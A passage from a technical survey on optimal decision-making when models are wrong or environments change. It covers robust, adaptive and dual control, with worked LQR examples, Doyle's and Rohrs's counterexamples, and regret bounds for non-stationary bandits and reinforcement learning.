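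Expected utility is the most defensible rule if the records are a good guide to today. The office route remains better as long as k averages less than 3⅓. If the building is changing and the records are out of date, the figure of 97 is unreliable. A defender of expected utility can still answer part of this challenge. For an owner who cares only about reaching 50 cans, no route is better than offices and corridors, whatever the probabilities, because that route succeeds whenever another does. Robust satisficing therefore agrees with expected utility for such an owner in this example. The alternatives also need a small world of their own. Maximin requires a list that includes the worst case, and robust satisficing requires somebody to specify which quantity might be wrong. All four rules would fail if something outside the model happened, such as a fire in the canteen.

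### From a goal to an agent that can reach it

The axioms concern what a goal can be, but they don't show that an agent can learn to reach it. For example, a lock might open only after the right sequence of 20 binary choices, with a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. This goal satisfies all five axioms, but an agent that tries sequences at random will need about a million attempts on average. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to define a task and using it to help an agent learn that task, and they explicitly limit their theorems to the first use.

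One of their experiments touches on the second. In a small grid world with a goal and a fire, where moves don't go as intended 35 per cent of the time, they defined two very cautious policies as acceptable and had their algorithm construct a reward from them. Q-learning soon found an acceptable policy with that reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies that were close to the acceptable ones but not quite the same. The constructed reward worked well partly because it was built using knowledge of which policies were good, which a designer facing an unfamiliar problem doesn't have.

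The five axioms also leave out the dynamics, since they refer only to histories. A person can prefer some histories to others without knowing how the world works or whether its rules will stay the same. A reward that scores histories can therefore remain valid when those rules change, even if every policy the agent has learned stops working. The same change can invalidate a reward that a designer derived from a list of acceptable policies, because whether a policy is acceptable depends on what its actions do.

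## Control theory: optimal controllers when the model of the system is wrong

An optimal controller is optimal for a particular model, and control engineers have long studied what happens when that model is wrong. The worked example of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a convenient place to start. Its plant obeys

next x = 1.2x + bu, with cost x² + u² at each step,

and the designer, who took b to be 1, arrived at a gain of 0.794. With that gain fixed, u is always −0.794x, so every step multiplies the deviation x by 1.2 − 0.794b. The deviation dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires b to lie between about 0.25 and 2.77.

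Suppose b falls because the actuator is wearing out. Starting from x = 10, the total cost rises from 195 at b = 1 to 459 at b = 0.5, although the best gain for the worn actuator would reduce it to 381. At b = 0.3 the cost is 2,183, while the best gain would give 739. Below 0.25 the corrections are too weak, so the deviation grows at every step and the cost has no limit. If b instead rises above 2.77, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it corrects, and x swings from side to side ever more widely. In all these cases a controller designed for the new b could still stabilise the plant.

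### Stability margins and Doyle's counterexample

Engineers describe this kind of tolerance with two numbers. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which an action's real effect can differ from its modelled effect without making the loop unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can have without becoming unstable, measured at the frequency where a signal returns round the loop at its original strength. By the 1970s, theorists had proved that a continuous-time LQR that measures the full state always has generous margins. It stays stable if its actions are as little as half as strong as modelled, or stronger than modelled by any factor, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. A controller that acts only at intervals, like the one above, has no such guarantee, but its margins approach these values as the intervals shrink.

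Most controllers cannot measure the full state. The standard design for them is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, which applies the LQR gain to a Kalman filter's estimate of the state and is optimal if the model is right. The filter uses the model to predict each measurement, then corrects its estimate in proportion to the prediction error. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

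Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and one measurement, y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where the designer chooses q. The optimal action is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the gap between the measured and predicted y, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

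Now let the real effect of the action be m times the modelled effect. The plant and the filter together have four state variables, and their stability depends on the roots of a polynomial of degree four. Its last two coefficients are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df,

and the loop can be stable only if both are positive. The second one requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df). With q and σ both at 1, the product df is 17.9 and the limit is 1.056. The full calculation also gives a lower limit of 0.92. An actuator 6 per cent stronger or 8 per cent weaker than the model therefore makes the optimal controller unstable. With q and σ at 10,000, an excess of one part in 10,000 is enough. Since d and f are always more than 4, no choice of q and σ raises the upper limit above 1.0625. If the controller could measure both states, it would tolerate any m above 0.47 with q at 1.

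The problem arises because the filter predicts the effect of every action on the assumption that m is 1. When the prediction is wrong, the filter treats the error as a disturbance in the state, and the controller responds to a disturbance that never happened. Margins also shrink as the designer penalises control effort less or assumes stronger disturbances. Doyle pointed out that engineers had regarded both changes as ways to make a design less sensitive.

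Doyle suggested making the controller more robust by designing its filter for noise that doesn't exist. If the designer pretends that a very strong disturbance, with an intensity of a million, enters through the actuator alone, the tolerated range of m widens to between 0.52 and about 6. The filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise, so average performance gets worse.

An LQR can become less tolerant of delay even as its phase margin grows. With both states measured, raising q from 1 to 1,000 increases the phase margin from 62 to 87 degrees, but the controller reacts so much faster that the longest delay it can tolerate falls from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds.

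### Acting as if the estimate were true

If the designer doesn't know the system, the obvious procedure is to estimate a model from data and then compute the optimal controller as though the estimate were exact. This is called *certainty equivalence*. A Kalman filter with an LQR applies the same procedure to an unknown state, and in that case it is optimal. It is generally not optimal when the model parameter b is unknown.

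A controller designed from a wrong model can still be very good. If the true b is 1 and the designer's estimate is 1.1, the computed gain is 0.75 instead of 0.794, and the cost is only 0.36 per cent above the optimum. With an estimate of 1.2, the cost is 1.3 per cent above the optimum. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost because the graph of cost against gain is flat at its lowest point.

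Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that this holds for linear-quadratic problems of any size, whether or not the controller sees the full state. If the errors in the matrices A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√N with N measurements, so this bound shrinks as 1/N. Four times the data cuts it to a quarter, but only halves the earlier bound by Recht and collaborators. The earlier bound is for a controller designed to allow for model error, and it holds for larger errors. Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller ε to guarantee a stable loop.

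The theorem and Doyle's counterexample are compatible. The theorem describes what happens on a given plant as the error goes to zero, and the counterexample shows that on some plants the error must be tiny before that description applies.

Mania and colleagues also considered a controller that learns while it runs, by adding random noise to its actions and updating its estimates. Noise of variance s adds about sT to the regret over T steps. It leaves a squared estimation error of about 1/(sT), which adds about 1/s over the same period. The two terms balance when s is about 1/√T, so the regret grows roughly as √T, and no method does much better. This regret is measured against the best controller for a plant that never changes. Work on online control also allows arbitrary disturbances. If b keeps drifting, old measurements become misleading, and the controller can't let the noise fade away.

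### Dual control: actions that also test the plant

The noise is necessary because a controller that always takes the action it estimates to be best learns little about the plant. Suppose the plant's coefficient a = 1.2 is also unknown to the controller. As long as u = −0.794x, the controller can learn only that x is multiplied by a − 0.794b = 0.41 at each step, so it cannot distinguish a plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 from one with a = 1.6 and b = 1.5. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) therefore adds a bonus to the objective for actions that reduce uncertainty, which keeps the computation about as simple as in ordinary LQR.

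The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum stated the problem in general form in 1960. When the dynamics are unknown, every action both steers the plant and provides information about it, and Feldbaum called the task of doing both well *dual control*. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that such a controller needs to combine caution with probing. Caution means acting less forcefully when the effect is uncertain. Suppose b has an expected value of 1 and a variance of V, and the controller is designed only to minimise the expected value of the next x². Its best gain is 1.2/(1 + V), which is 1.2 if b is certain but 0.6 if V is 1. However, small actions reveal little about b, so a controller that is only cautious may stay uncertain. Probing means acting more forcefully than the immediate task requires, to learn about the system.

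In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) study a model simple enough to show the value of probing. It can be pictured as a dial whose ideal setting is an unknown number θ. At each step the controller chooses a setting u, incurs a loss of (u − θ)² that it can't see, and observes θu plus noise of variance 1. If its belief about θ has mean m and variance P before the observation, the variance afterwards is P/(1 + Pu²), so it learns nothing about θ from a setting of zero.

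Suppose the estimate m is 0 and its variance P is 4, with two steps to go. A certainty-equivalent controller sets the dial to 0 both times, for an expected cost of 4 + 4 = 8. Setting the dial to 0.87 at the first step raises that step's expected cost to 4.75 but reduces the variance to 1. The controller then sets the dial to its new estimate, at an expected cost of 1. The expected total is 5.75, and no other first setting gives a lower one.

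With more steps, each probe changes the beliefs on which all later probes depend, and even this small problem generally has no formula for its solution. Wang and colleagues instead ask when an action's value as a test makes no difference. The condition is that the expected future cost, J(m, P), satisfies the heat equation, ∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m². A future cost of m² + P satisfies it, because this is the expected value of θ², which learning doesn't change on average. The future cost in the dial example, P, doesn't satisfy it, so probing can be worthwhile.

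In larger problems, the exact solution can't be computed. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025) considers an agent that learns the transition probabilities of an environment by counting the transitions it observes. The counts have to be part of the state, so the number of states grows exponentially with time. Some tests also can't be undone. In one example, the agent has 20 steps to learn about an environment with a state it can't leave. The environment's rules are fixed, but the best policy changes with time, avoiding that state for six steps and entering it on the seventh.

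Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates dual control with what machine learning researchers call Bayesian reinforcement learning, and distinguishes it from adaptive control, which accounts only for past observations. In practice designers use approximate methods, many of which start from a cautious controller and add some form of probing, according to Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002).

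### Robust control: the worst case in a set of models

Robust control avoids the need to learn. The designer states a set of models that ought to contain the real plant and looks for the controller whose worst result within the set is best. Suppose that b could be anywhere between 0.4 and 2. The best fixed gain for the worst case is then exactly 1. This is how its cost compares with that of the original gain, again from x = 10:

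| True b | Gain 0.794 | Gain 1 | Best gain for that b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no limit | 2,051 | 969 |
| 0.4 | 737 | 556 | 500 |
| 1 | 195 | 208 | 195 |
| 2 | 192 | 556 | 130 |
| 2.5 | 423 | no limit | 120 |

The robust gain lowers the worst cost within the set from 737 to 556, but it raises the cost slightly when b is 1 and much more when b is 2. It has no guarantee outside the set. At b = 2.5 it makes the system unstable, although the original gain still stabilises it.

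For realistic plants, a designer can't check every model in the set. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025) uses a method that alternates between tuning the controller for a list of models and searching the set for the model on which that controller performs worst. On the plant above, it would start with b = 1 and a gain of 0.794. The worst case for that gain is b = 0.4, so the designer adds it to the list and retunes, which gives a gain of 1.33. This gain is unstable at b = 2, so the designer adds that value too. Retuning for all three values gives a gain of 1, and no other b in the set gives a worse result, so the procedure ends. Even in larger problems, the list usually stays short.

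The "H-infinity" in that title refers to the most a loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. This matters for model errors because an error in b acts like a disturbance generated by the loop itself. If the true b is 1 + Δ, the plant behaves like the model with an added disturbance of Δu. The controller with gain 0.794 responds to a constant disturbance of 1 with an action of about 1.34 in the opposite direction, which is its largest amplification. If Δ is smaller in magnitude than 1/1.34, or about 0.75, the disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop, so the loop is stable. This argument, the *small-gain theorem*, guarantees stability for b between 0.25 and 1.75. The guarantee is conservative, since the real upper limit is 2.77, but the theorem applies to plants of any size and still holds when the error changes from one step to the next.

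Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that the real system can be worse than the worst case in the set a robust controller is designed for. The designer may have to leave some possible plants out of the set to make the problem solvable, and the risk from these plants can exceed the small risk that a designer openly accepts in a probabilistic design. As the last row of the table illustrates, the robust gain is the more dangerous choice if b = 2.5 is more likely than values near 0.4.

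No fixed gain works if the sign of b is unknown, because the gain must lie between 0.2 and 2.2 when b is 1 and between −2.2 and −0.2 when b is −1. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) handles this case by combining the worst-case approach with dual control. The controller keeps a running summary of past states and actions. If the data leave the sign uncertain and the deviation is large enough to matter, it adds a random component to its action. Once it has enough data, it becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller.

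Rantzer simulated an unstable plant with two state variables. The controller did nothing for three steps, because exploring was not yet worthwhile, then randomised a single action and quickly learned the parameters. For every plant in the set, the theorem bounds the expected total cost by a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance. It assumes that the matrix A is known and that there is a single input. An earlier paper, *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025), gives an exact formula for the optimal cost in a special case where every state variable has its own actuator.

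### Adaptive control: re-estimating during operation

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. The idea came from aviation in the 1950s, because an aircraft responds so differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes that no single set of gains suits them all. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, the first widely known method was the *MIT rule*. It moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error between the plant's output and that of a *reference model*, which represents the desired behaviour. Engineers soon found that the rule can make a loop unstable if the error responds to the parameters with a lag.

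They replaced it with rules derived from a proof of stability. The main tool is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero only at the desired state and never increases. A plant with one unknown number, a, shows how it works:

Plant: dx/dt = ax + u

Desired behaviour: dxₘ/dt = −xₘ + r, where r is the command

Controller: u = θx + r

If the controller knew a, it would set θ to θ* = −1 − a, and the plant would match the desired behaviour exactly. It doesn't, so it adjusts θ at the rate

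dθ/dt = −γxe, where e = x − xₘ

and γ here is the speed of adaptation. Now take V = e² + (θ − θ*)²/γ. The equations give de/dt = −e + (θ − θ*)x, and when one differentiates V, the terms that contain the unknown θ* cancel. What is left is dV/dt = −2e². V therefore never rises, θ stays bounded and, for a bounded command, the error goes to zero.

The controller succeeds without knowing a, but θ may not reach θ*. If the command is zero, x and e decay to zero and θ stops changing, whether or not it has reached θ*. To learn the true value, the controller needs a command that keeps the plant moving in sufficiently varied ways, which engineers call *persistent excitation*. The proof also assumes that a is constant, that nothing disturbs the plant and that the plant is first-order.

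### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens without the last two assumptions. Their controller was designed for a plant that responds to a change of input within about a second. The simulated plant had an additional stage that responds about 15 times as fast, of the kind that designers routinely ignore. In engineers' notation the two stages were 2/(s + 1) and 229/(s² + 30s + 229). They ran the controller with various commands and with disturbances added to the output:

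| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | output settles with an error, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the response lags by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign. A designer can keep such frequencies out of the commands. The last two rows are more worrying because they show that a disturbance at an ordinary frequency, or even a constant one, can make the loop unstable. When the command was constant, Rohrs and colleagues found no frequency at which a sinusoidal disturbance failed to do this.

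This happens because the adaptation rule adds up the product of x and e over time. A disturbance d in the measured output appears in both, so the product contains d², which is never negative, and the feedback gain drifts steadily in one direction while the output looks fine. If the plant were first order, the drift would do no harm, because a higher gain would only make the response faster. With the fast stage included, feedback is unstable at any gain above about 17. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The drift is proportional to d², so halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long to develop.

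These results caused much argument among specialists in adaptive control, whose proofs were correct but relied on assumptions that no physical plant satisfies. Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the remedies that followed into those that keep the adaptation rule and rely on persistent excitation, and those that change the rule.

Excitation helps because a well-excited adaptive loop recovers quickly from small errors, which gives it some tolerance. Rohrs and colleagues warned that this tolerance may be extremely small and that the excitation has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. In a commentary printed with their paper, the control theorist Karl Åström proposed monitoring the excitation, following the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". If the excitation is too weak, the controller can add perturbations, as in dual control, or stop adapting for a while.

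A *dead zone* is the simplest change to the rule. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) uses a version that adjusts the parameters only while the error is larger than a threshold, so a small disturbance can no longer make them drift. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) compared adaptive autopilots with and without a dead zone on a simulated quadcopter. Both followed the planned path equally well, and better than an autopilot with fixed gains, but without a dead zone the gains drifted and the quadcopter's pitch oscillated rapidly. The drawback of a dead zone is that the controller never tries to remove errors below the threshold.

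*Projection* instead puts a hard limit on the adapted gain. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that, with suitable limits, a controller like the one above keeps all signals bounded for any bounded command. The theorem covers a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's plant. The limit has to be wide enough for every value of *a* that might occur and tight enough to keep the fast dynamics stable, so the designer must know something about both. Adaptive control therefore needs a stated set of plants, as robust control does.

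Another option is to adapt slowly. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a condition under which slow adaptation is stable, as part of a wider effort to make adaptive controllers tolerate modelling errors. However, a controller that adapts slowly may not keep up with a plant that changes quickly.

### Learned controllers with stability guarantees

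Interest in these questions has revived because engineers now train neural networks to control machines. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees that each family of methods can offer, and for model-free reinforcement learning it lists "none intrinsic". Methods that learn a model can offer stronger guarantees if they also estimate how wrong the model may be and treat the error as a disturbance.

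The property they then aim for is usually *input-to-state stability*. It says that the deviation is never more than the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting point and fades with time, and one that depends on the largest disturbance. For the LQR example with b = 1 and a disturbance w at each step, the bound after k steps is

|x| ≤ 0.406ᵏ |x₀| + 1.68 × (largest |w|).

No such formula is available for a neural network, so researchers train a second network to serve as a Lyapunov function. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains that this is difficult mainly because training uses a finite number of points, while stability has to hold everywhere in a region. In one established solution, a learner proposes a controller and a Lyapunov function, and a solver searches for a state where the function does not decrease. Each such state is added to the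 next round of training. The paper itself aims to obtain provably stable neural controllers for plants whose equations are unknown.

Other methods build stability in from the start. The controller in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) is a linear gain plus a learned correction that shrinks with the square of the distance from the target. Near the target the linear part dominates, so the loop is stable there whatever the network has learned. This guarantee is only local, and it requires a correct linear model of the plant around the target. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a controller acting on a learned, compressed version of the state stabilises the full plant, and it bounds how much disturbances are amplified.

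A *safety filter* checks a learned controller's actions without changing the controller. In the predictive version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the filter passes an action if, according to the model, the plant can be brought back to a safe region afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that meets this condition.

The difficulty is knowing which states are safe. Suppose a plant follows the equation next x = 1.2x + bu, where x must stay between −10 and 10 and the control input u is limited to between −1 and 1. With b = 1, the strongest correction can shrink a deviation from zero only if the deviation is smaller than 5. A deviation of 6 is still within the limits, but it will grow past them whatever the controller does. If b falls to 0.5, the threshold drops from 5 to 2.5. A filter that still uses the old model will then approve actions that lead to states from which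 the plant can't recover.

Updating the controller during operation is also risky, because switching between controllers that are each stable can produce an unstable loop. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) gives conditions on the gain of each new neural controller that keep the loop stable through a series of updates. A drifting b would require updating the model of the plant at the same time, which the paper suggests as future work.

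## Learning theory: what a changing environment costs any learner

Control theorists mostly ask whether a controlled system stays stable, while learning theorists ask how much reward an agent must lose because it can't know how its environment will change. Some of the learning theorists' answers hold for every learner, even one with unlimited memory and computing power.

### Static regret, dynamic regret and the variation budget

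The simplest problem of this kind is a *bandit*, a decision problem with a single state. Suppose the can-collecting robot chooses at every step between an east office and a west office. For the first 500 steps, a visit to the east office brings in a can with probability 0.9. Then most of its staff move out, and the probability falls to 0.1 for the next 500 steps. The probability in the west office is 0.5 throughout.

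*Static regret* compares the robot with the best single action for the whole period. Always going east yields 500 cans on average, and so does always going west, so a robot that always goes west has no static regret. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best action at every step. Going east for the first half and west for the second yields 450 + 250 = 700 cans, so the same robot has a dynamic regret of 200. (Another standard, hindsight rationality, compares an agent with systematic deviations from its own behaviour.)

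If the environment can change without limit, no learner can guarantee low dynamic regret. If a coin toss decided at every step which office had the cans, no robot could do better than guess. Theorists therefore cap the total change at a *variation budget*, V. The total is the sum, over all T steps, of the largest change in any action's expected reward since the previous step. The example has a single change of 0.8, so a budget of 0.8 is enough. The budget doesn't restrict when the changes happen or what form they take.

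### Restarting the learner

A learner can cope with change by regularly discarding everything it has learned. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) analyses a policy that divides the T steps into blocks of D steps and starts a new learner in each block. This approach has two drawbacks.

One loss comes from learning again in each block. To tell apart two actions whose expected rewards differ by g, a learner needs about 1/g² tries, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If half of those tries go to the worse action, the learner loses about 1/g. If g is smaller than 1/√D, the block ends before the learner can tell the actions apart, but the learner then loses at most gD, which is less than √D. The worst-case loss is therefore about √D per block, or about T/√D over all T/D blocks.

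The other cost comes from drift. Suppose the expected rewards change by a total of v within a block. An action that is best at one moment in the block can fall short of the best action at another moment by at most 2v, since its own reward may drop by v while another rises by v. Over D steps that costs at most 2vD, and over all blocks at most 2VD. Ignoring constants, the regret is therefore about

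T/√D + VD.

Short blocks make the first term large and long blocks the second. The two are equal when D = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) T^(2/3). For a million steps and a budget of 1, the terms are:

| Block length D | Learning cost T/√D | Drift cost VD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 100,000 |

Restarting about every 10,000 steps works best and gives a regret of about 10,000. In an environment that never changed, a learner that never restarted would have a regret of about √T, or 1,000. A total change no larger than the range of a single reward can therefore increase the regret tenfold.

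The argument works only if the learner's guarantee still holds when rewards drift within a block. The 2014 policy uses Exp3, an algorithm that does nearly as well as the best single action for any sequence of rewards, even one an adversary picked. With two actions, the policy's formula for the block length gives about 11,150 steps.

Dividing by T gives a regret per step of (V/T)^(1/3). If V stays at 1, this is 0.01 for a million steps and 0.001 for a billion, so an agent that runs long enough gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. But if the environment keeps changing at the same pace, V grows in proportion to T, and V/T stays constant. At one unit of change per million steps, the agent has to restart every 10,000 steps and loses about 0.01 per step, however long it runs. Reducing the loss to a tenth would require the environment to change a thousand times more slowly.

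### Why no learner does better

In the worst case, even a cleverer method can't avoid the loss that comes with restarts. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) sketches a proof in which the environment also changes block by block, and the numbers in the example above can be used to illustrate it.

Suppose the million steps are divided into 100 blocks of 10,000. Before each block, a coin toss decides which office yields a can with probability 0.505 and which with probability 0.495. If the robot spends an entire block measuring, with 5,000 visits to each office, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.01, as large as the difference itself. The robot therefore has only weak evidence about which office is better by the time the coin is tossed again. A robot that guesses loses 0.005 per step on average, or 5,000 over the million steps, and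 the best possible learner reduces this only by a constant factor. The expected rewards change by 0.01 at most 99 times, for a total of at most 0.99, which is within a budget of 1.

For general T and V, the same construction gives a regret of at least a constant times V^(1/3) T^(2/3), so the restarting policy has the best possible rate. Cheung and colleagues proved the corresponding result, with a rate of d^(2/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3), for problems such as pricing, where the reward depends linearly on d features of the action.

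The proof relies on many changes that are each too small to notice. A single large change is far less harmful. If the environment consists of S stationary stretches, the unavoidable regret grows as √(ST), according to *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026). One abrupt change in a million steps therefore gives a regret of about 1,400, compared with 10,000 for the hundred small changes, although both cases fit within a variation budget of 1. The budget measures how far the environment moves, but a learner's losses also depend on how easily it can detect the movement. The bound of 10,000 limits what any learner can guarantee, and regret may be lower in many real environments.

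### Other ways to forget

Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that periodic restarts, a sliding window over recent observations and gradual discounting of old ones all reach the optimal rate. All three methods limit how long old data can influence decisions.

Without such a limit, an agent can be confidently wrong. Suppose the robot has visited the east office 10,000 times when the probability of a can was 0.9 and 1,000 times since it fell to 0.1. The average over all visits is 0.83, with a standard error of about 0.004, although the true probability is now 0.1. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in agents that learn a model of the dynamics. Its bound on the model's error has one term for statistical uncertainty, which more data reduces, and another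 for drift over the period the data cover, which more data increases. The model's uncertainty estimate covers only the statistical term.

In one experiment, agents learned to control a pendulum whose motor abruptly lost strength, like the worn actuator in the linear-quadratic example. Those that restarted their learning or used a sliding window of recent data recovered. An otherwise similar agent that used all its past data kept planning for the old motor and failed to adapt.

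### Changing Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, both the dynamics and the rewards can change, and both kinds of change count towards the variation budget. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the restarting idea to this case with RestartQ-UCB, a form of Q-learning for tasks divided into episodes. The algorithm sets every estimate to the highest possible return at the start and again at each restart. It then lowers the estimates as data come in, so that the agent keeps trying any action that might still be the best. It also adds a margin for the change that may have happened since the last restart.

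For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret grows at most as

(SAV)^(1/3) H T^(2/3),

if one ignores logarithmic factors. Mao and colleagues also proved the first lower bound for changing MDPs, which is the same except that H is raised to the power 2/3. The dependence on V and T is thus the same as in a bandit, but now the size of the problem multiplies it. Take 100 states, 10 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a budget of 1. Over a million steps, the formula gives 10 × 10 × 10,000 = 1,000,000. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is the most that any agent could lose, so (constants aside) the theorem promises nothing until the agent has run for much longer.

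"Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes: The Blessing of (More) Optimism" extends sliding windows from bandits to MDPs, using a model of the dynamics, and identifies an additional danger. A model fitted to observations from several versions of an environment may wrongly suggest that the agent can hardly get from one state to another. The paper's remedy is to widen the range of models that the agent considers plausible, beyond what statistics alone would require.

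Other agents are a common source of change. When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's policy is part of the dynamics the others face, so the environment is non-stationary for all of them even if its physical rules are fixed. Mao and colleagues show that RestartQ-UCB can handle an opponent whose policy changes slowly.

### When nobody knows how much will change

The best block length, (T/V)^(2/3), depends on V, the total amount of change, which a learner that can't predict the changes will rarely know. Cheung and colleagues consider setting the window as if V were 1. This works well when V is small, but the bound on regret grows in proportion to V and becomes worthless once V exceeds T^(1/3), which is 100 for a million steps.

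Their better solution, *bandit-over-bandit*, learns the window length. It divides time into blocks, and a second bandit algorithm picks a window length for each block based on the rewards from earlier choices. The regret then grows as V^(1/4) T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in the running example instead of 10,000. Mao and colleagues apply a similar method to MDPs in their Double-Restart Q-UCB algorithm.

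In 2021, Wei and Luo achieved the rate T^(2/3) for episodic problems without knowing V. Their method runs many copies of an algorithm designed for stationary environments and switches among them. Mao and colleagues point out that the method needs a lot of memory and that its bound grows faster with the episode length. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* adds that, for tasks without episodes, the method still requires advance knowledge of either V or the time needed to travel between states. The table compares the bounds for the MDP described above, this time with a billion steps and without constants or logarithms.

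| Method | Must know V? | Regret bound | Share of all possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | Yes | (SAV)^(1/3) H T^(2/3) | 10% |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB | No | (SAV)^(1/3) H T^(2/3) + (HT)^(3/4) | 13% |
| Wei and Luo's method | No | (SAV)^(1/3) H^(5/3) T^(2/3) | 46% |
| Sliding windows with a learned model | No | S^(2/3) A^(1/2) V^(1/4) H T^(3/4) | over 100% |
| Lower bound for any method | – | (SAV)^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3) | 5% |

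These are worst-case guarantees, and practical performance can be quite different. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, criticise RestartQ-UCB for forgetting everything when it restarts and for restarting on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. In their adaptive version, the agent restarts only when it expects to gain from it. Suppose ten periods remain, and the agent now earns 40 per period but earned 70 in its best period so far. Learning from scratch took one period, in which it earned 20. It expects 400 from carrying on and 20 + 9 × 70 = 650 from restarting, so it restarts. With one period left, it would carry on, because it would expect 40 from doing so and only 20 from restarting.

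They also tried *partial* restarts, which raise each estimate only as far as the variation budget requires, and *selective* restarts, which change only some of the estimates. The best results had 74 per cent less regret than RestartQ-UCB in one test environment and 91 per cent less in the other. Both were small simulations, and the new versions don't come with a proof of the original bound.

Adaptive restarts can also miss improvements, because the agent monitors only its own reward, which falls if the action it uses gets worse but stays the same if an action it has abandoned gets better. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates the reward lost in discovering such improvements from the reward lost in averaging out noise. Even without noise, when one try reveals an action's current value, an agent with K actions has to recheck them from time to time. Over T steps, it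 loses up to KT/D by checking all of them every D steps, and about VD to changes between checks. These losses balance at √(KVT), or about 1,400 for two actions, a million steps and a budget V of 1. The rest of the roughly 10,000 lost in the noisy problem is due to noise.

Zhang also calculates how much an agent loses by not knowing whether anything will change. Suppose that one of two actions is better by 0.5 per step, but the other may improve at some unknown time and become better by 0.5. An agent willing to lose only 10 over a million steps if this never happens can check the other action 20 times, or once every 50,000 steps. If the other action does improve, the agent may go 50,000 steps without noticing and lose about 25,000. An agent willing to lose 500 can check every 1,000 steps, and Zhang's formula puts its loss after a change at about 1,000. Every policy faces this trade-off, because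 an agent that loses very little when nothing changes must check rarely, which makes it slow to notice a change.

### The cost of computing a new solution

Regret measures lost reward but not computation. An agent that learns exactly what has changed still has to work out how to respond. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked how long this takes when the change is as small as possible.

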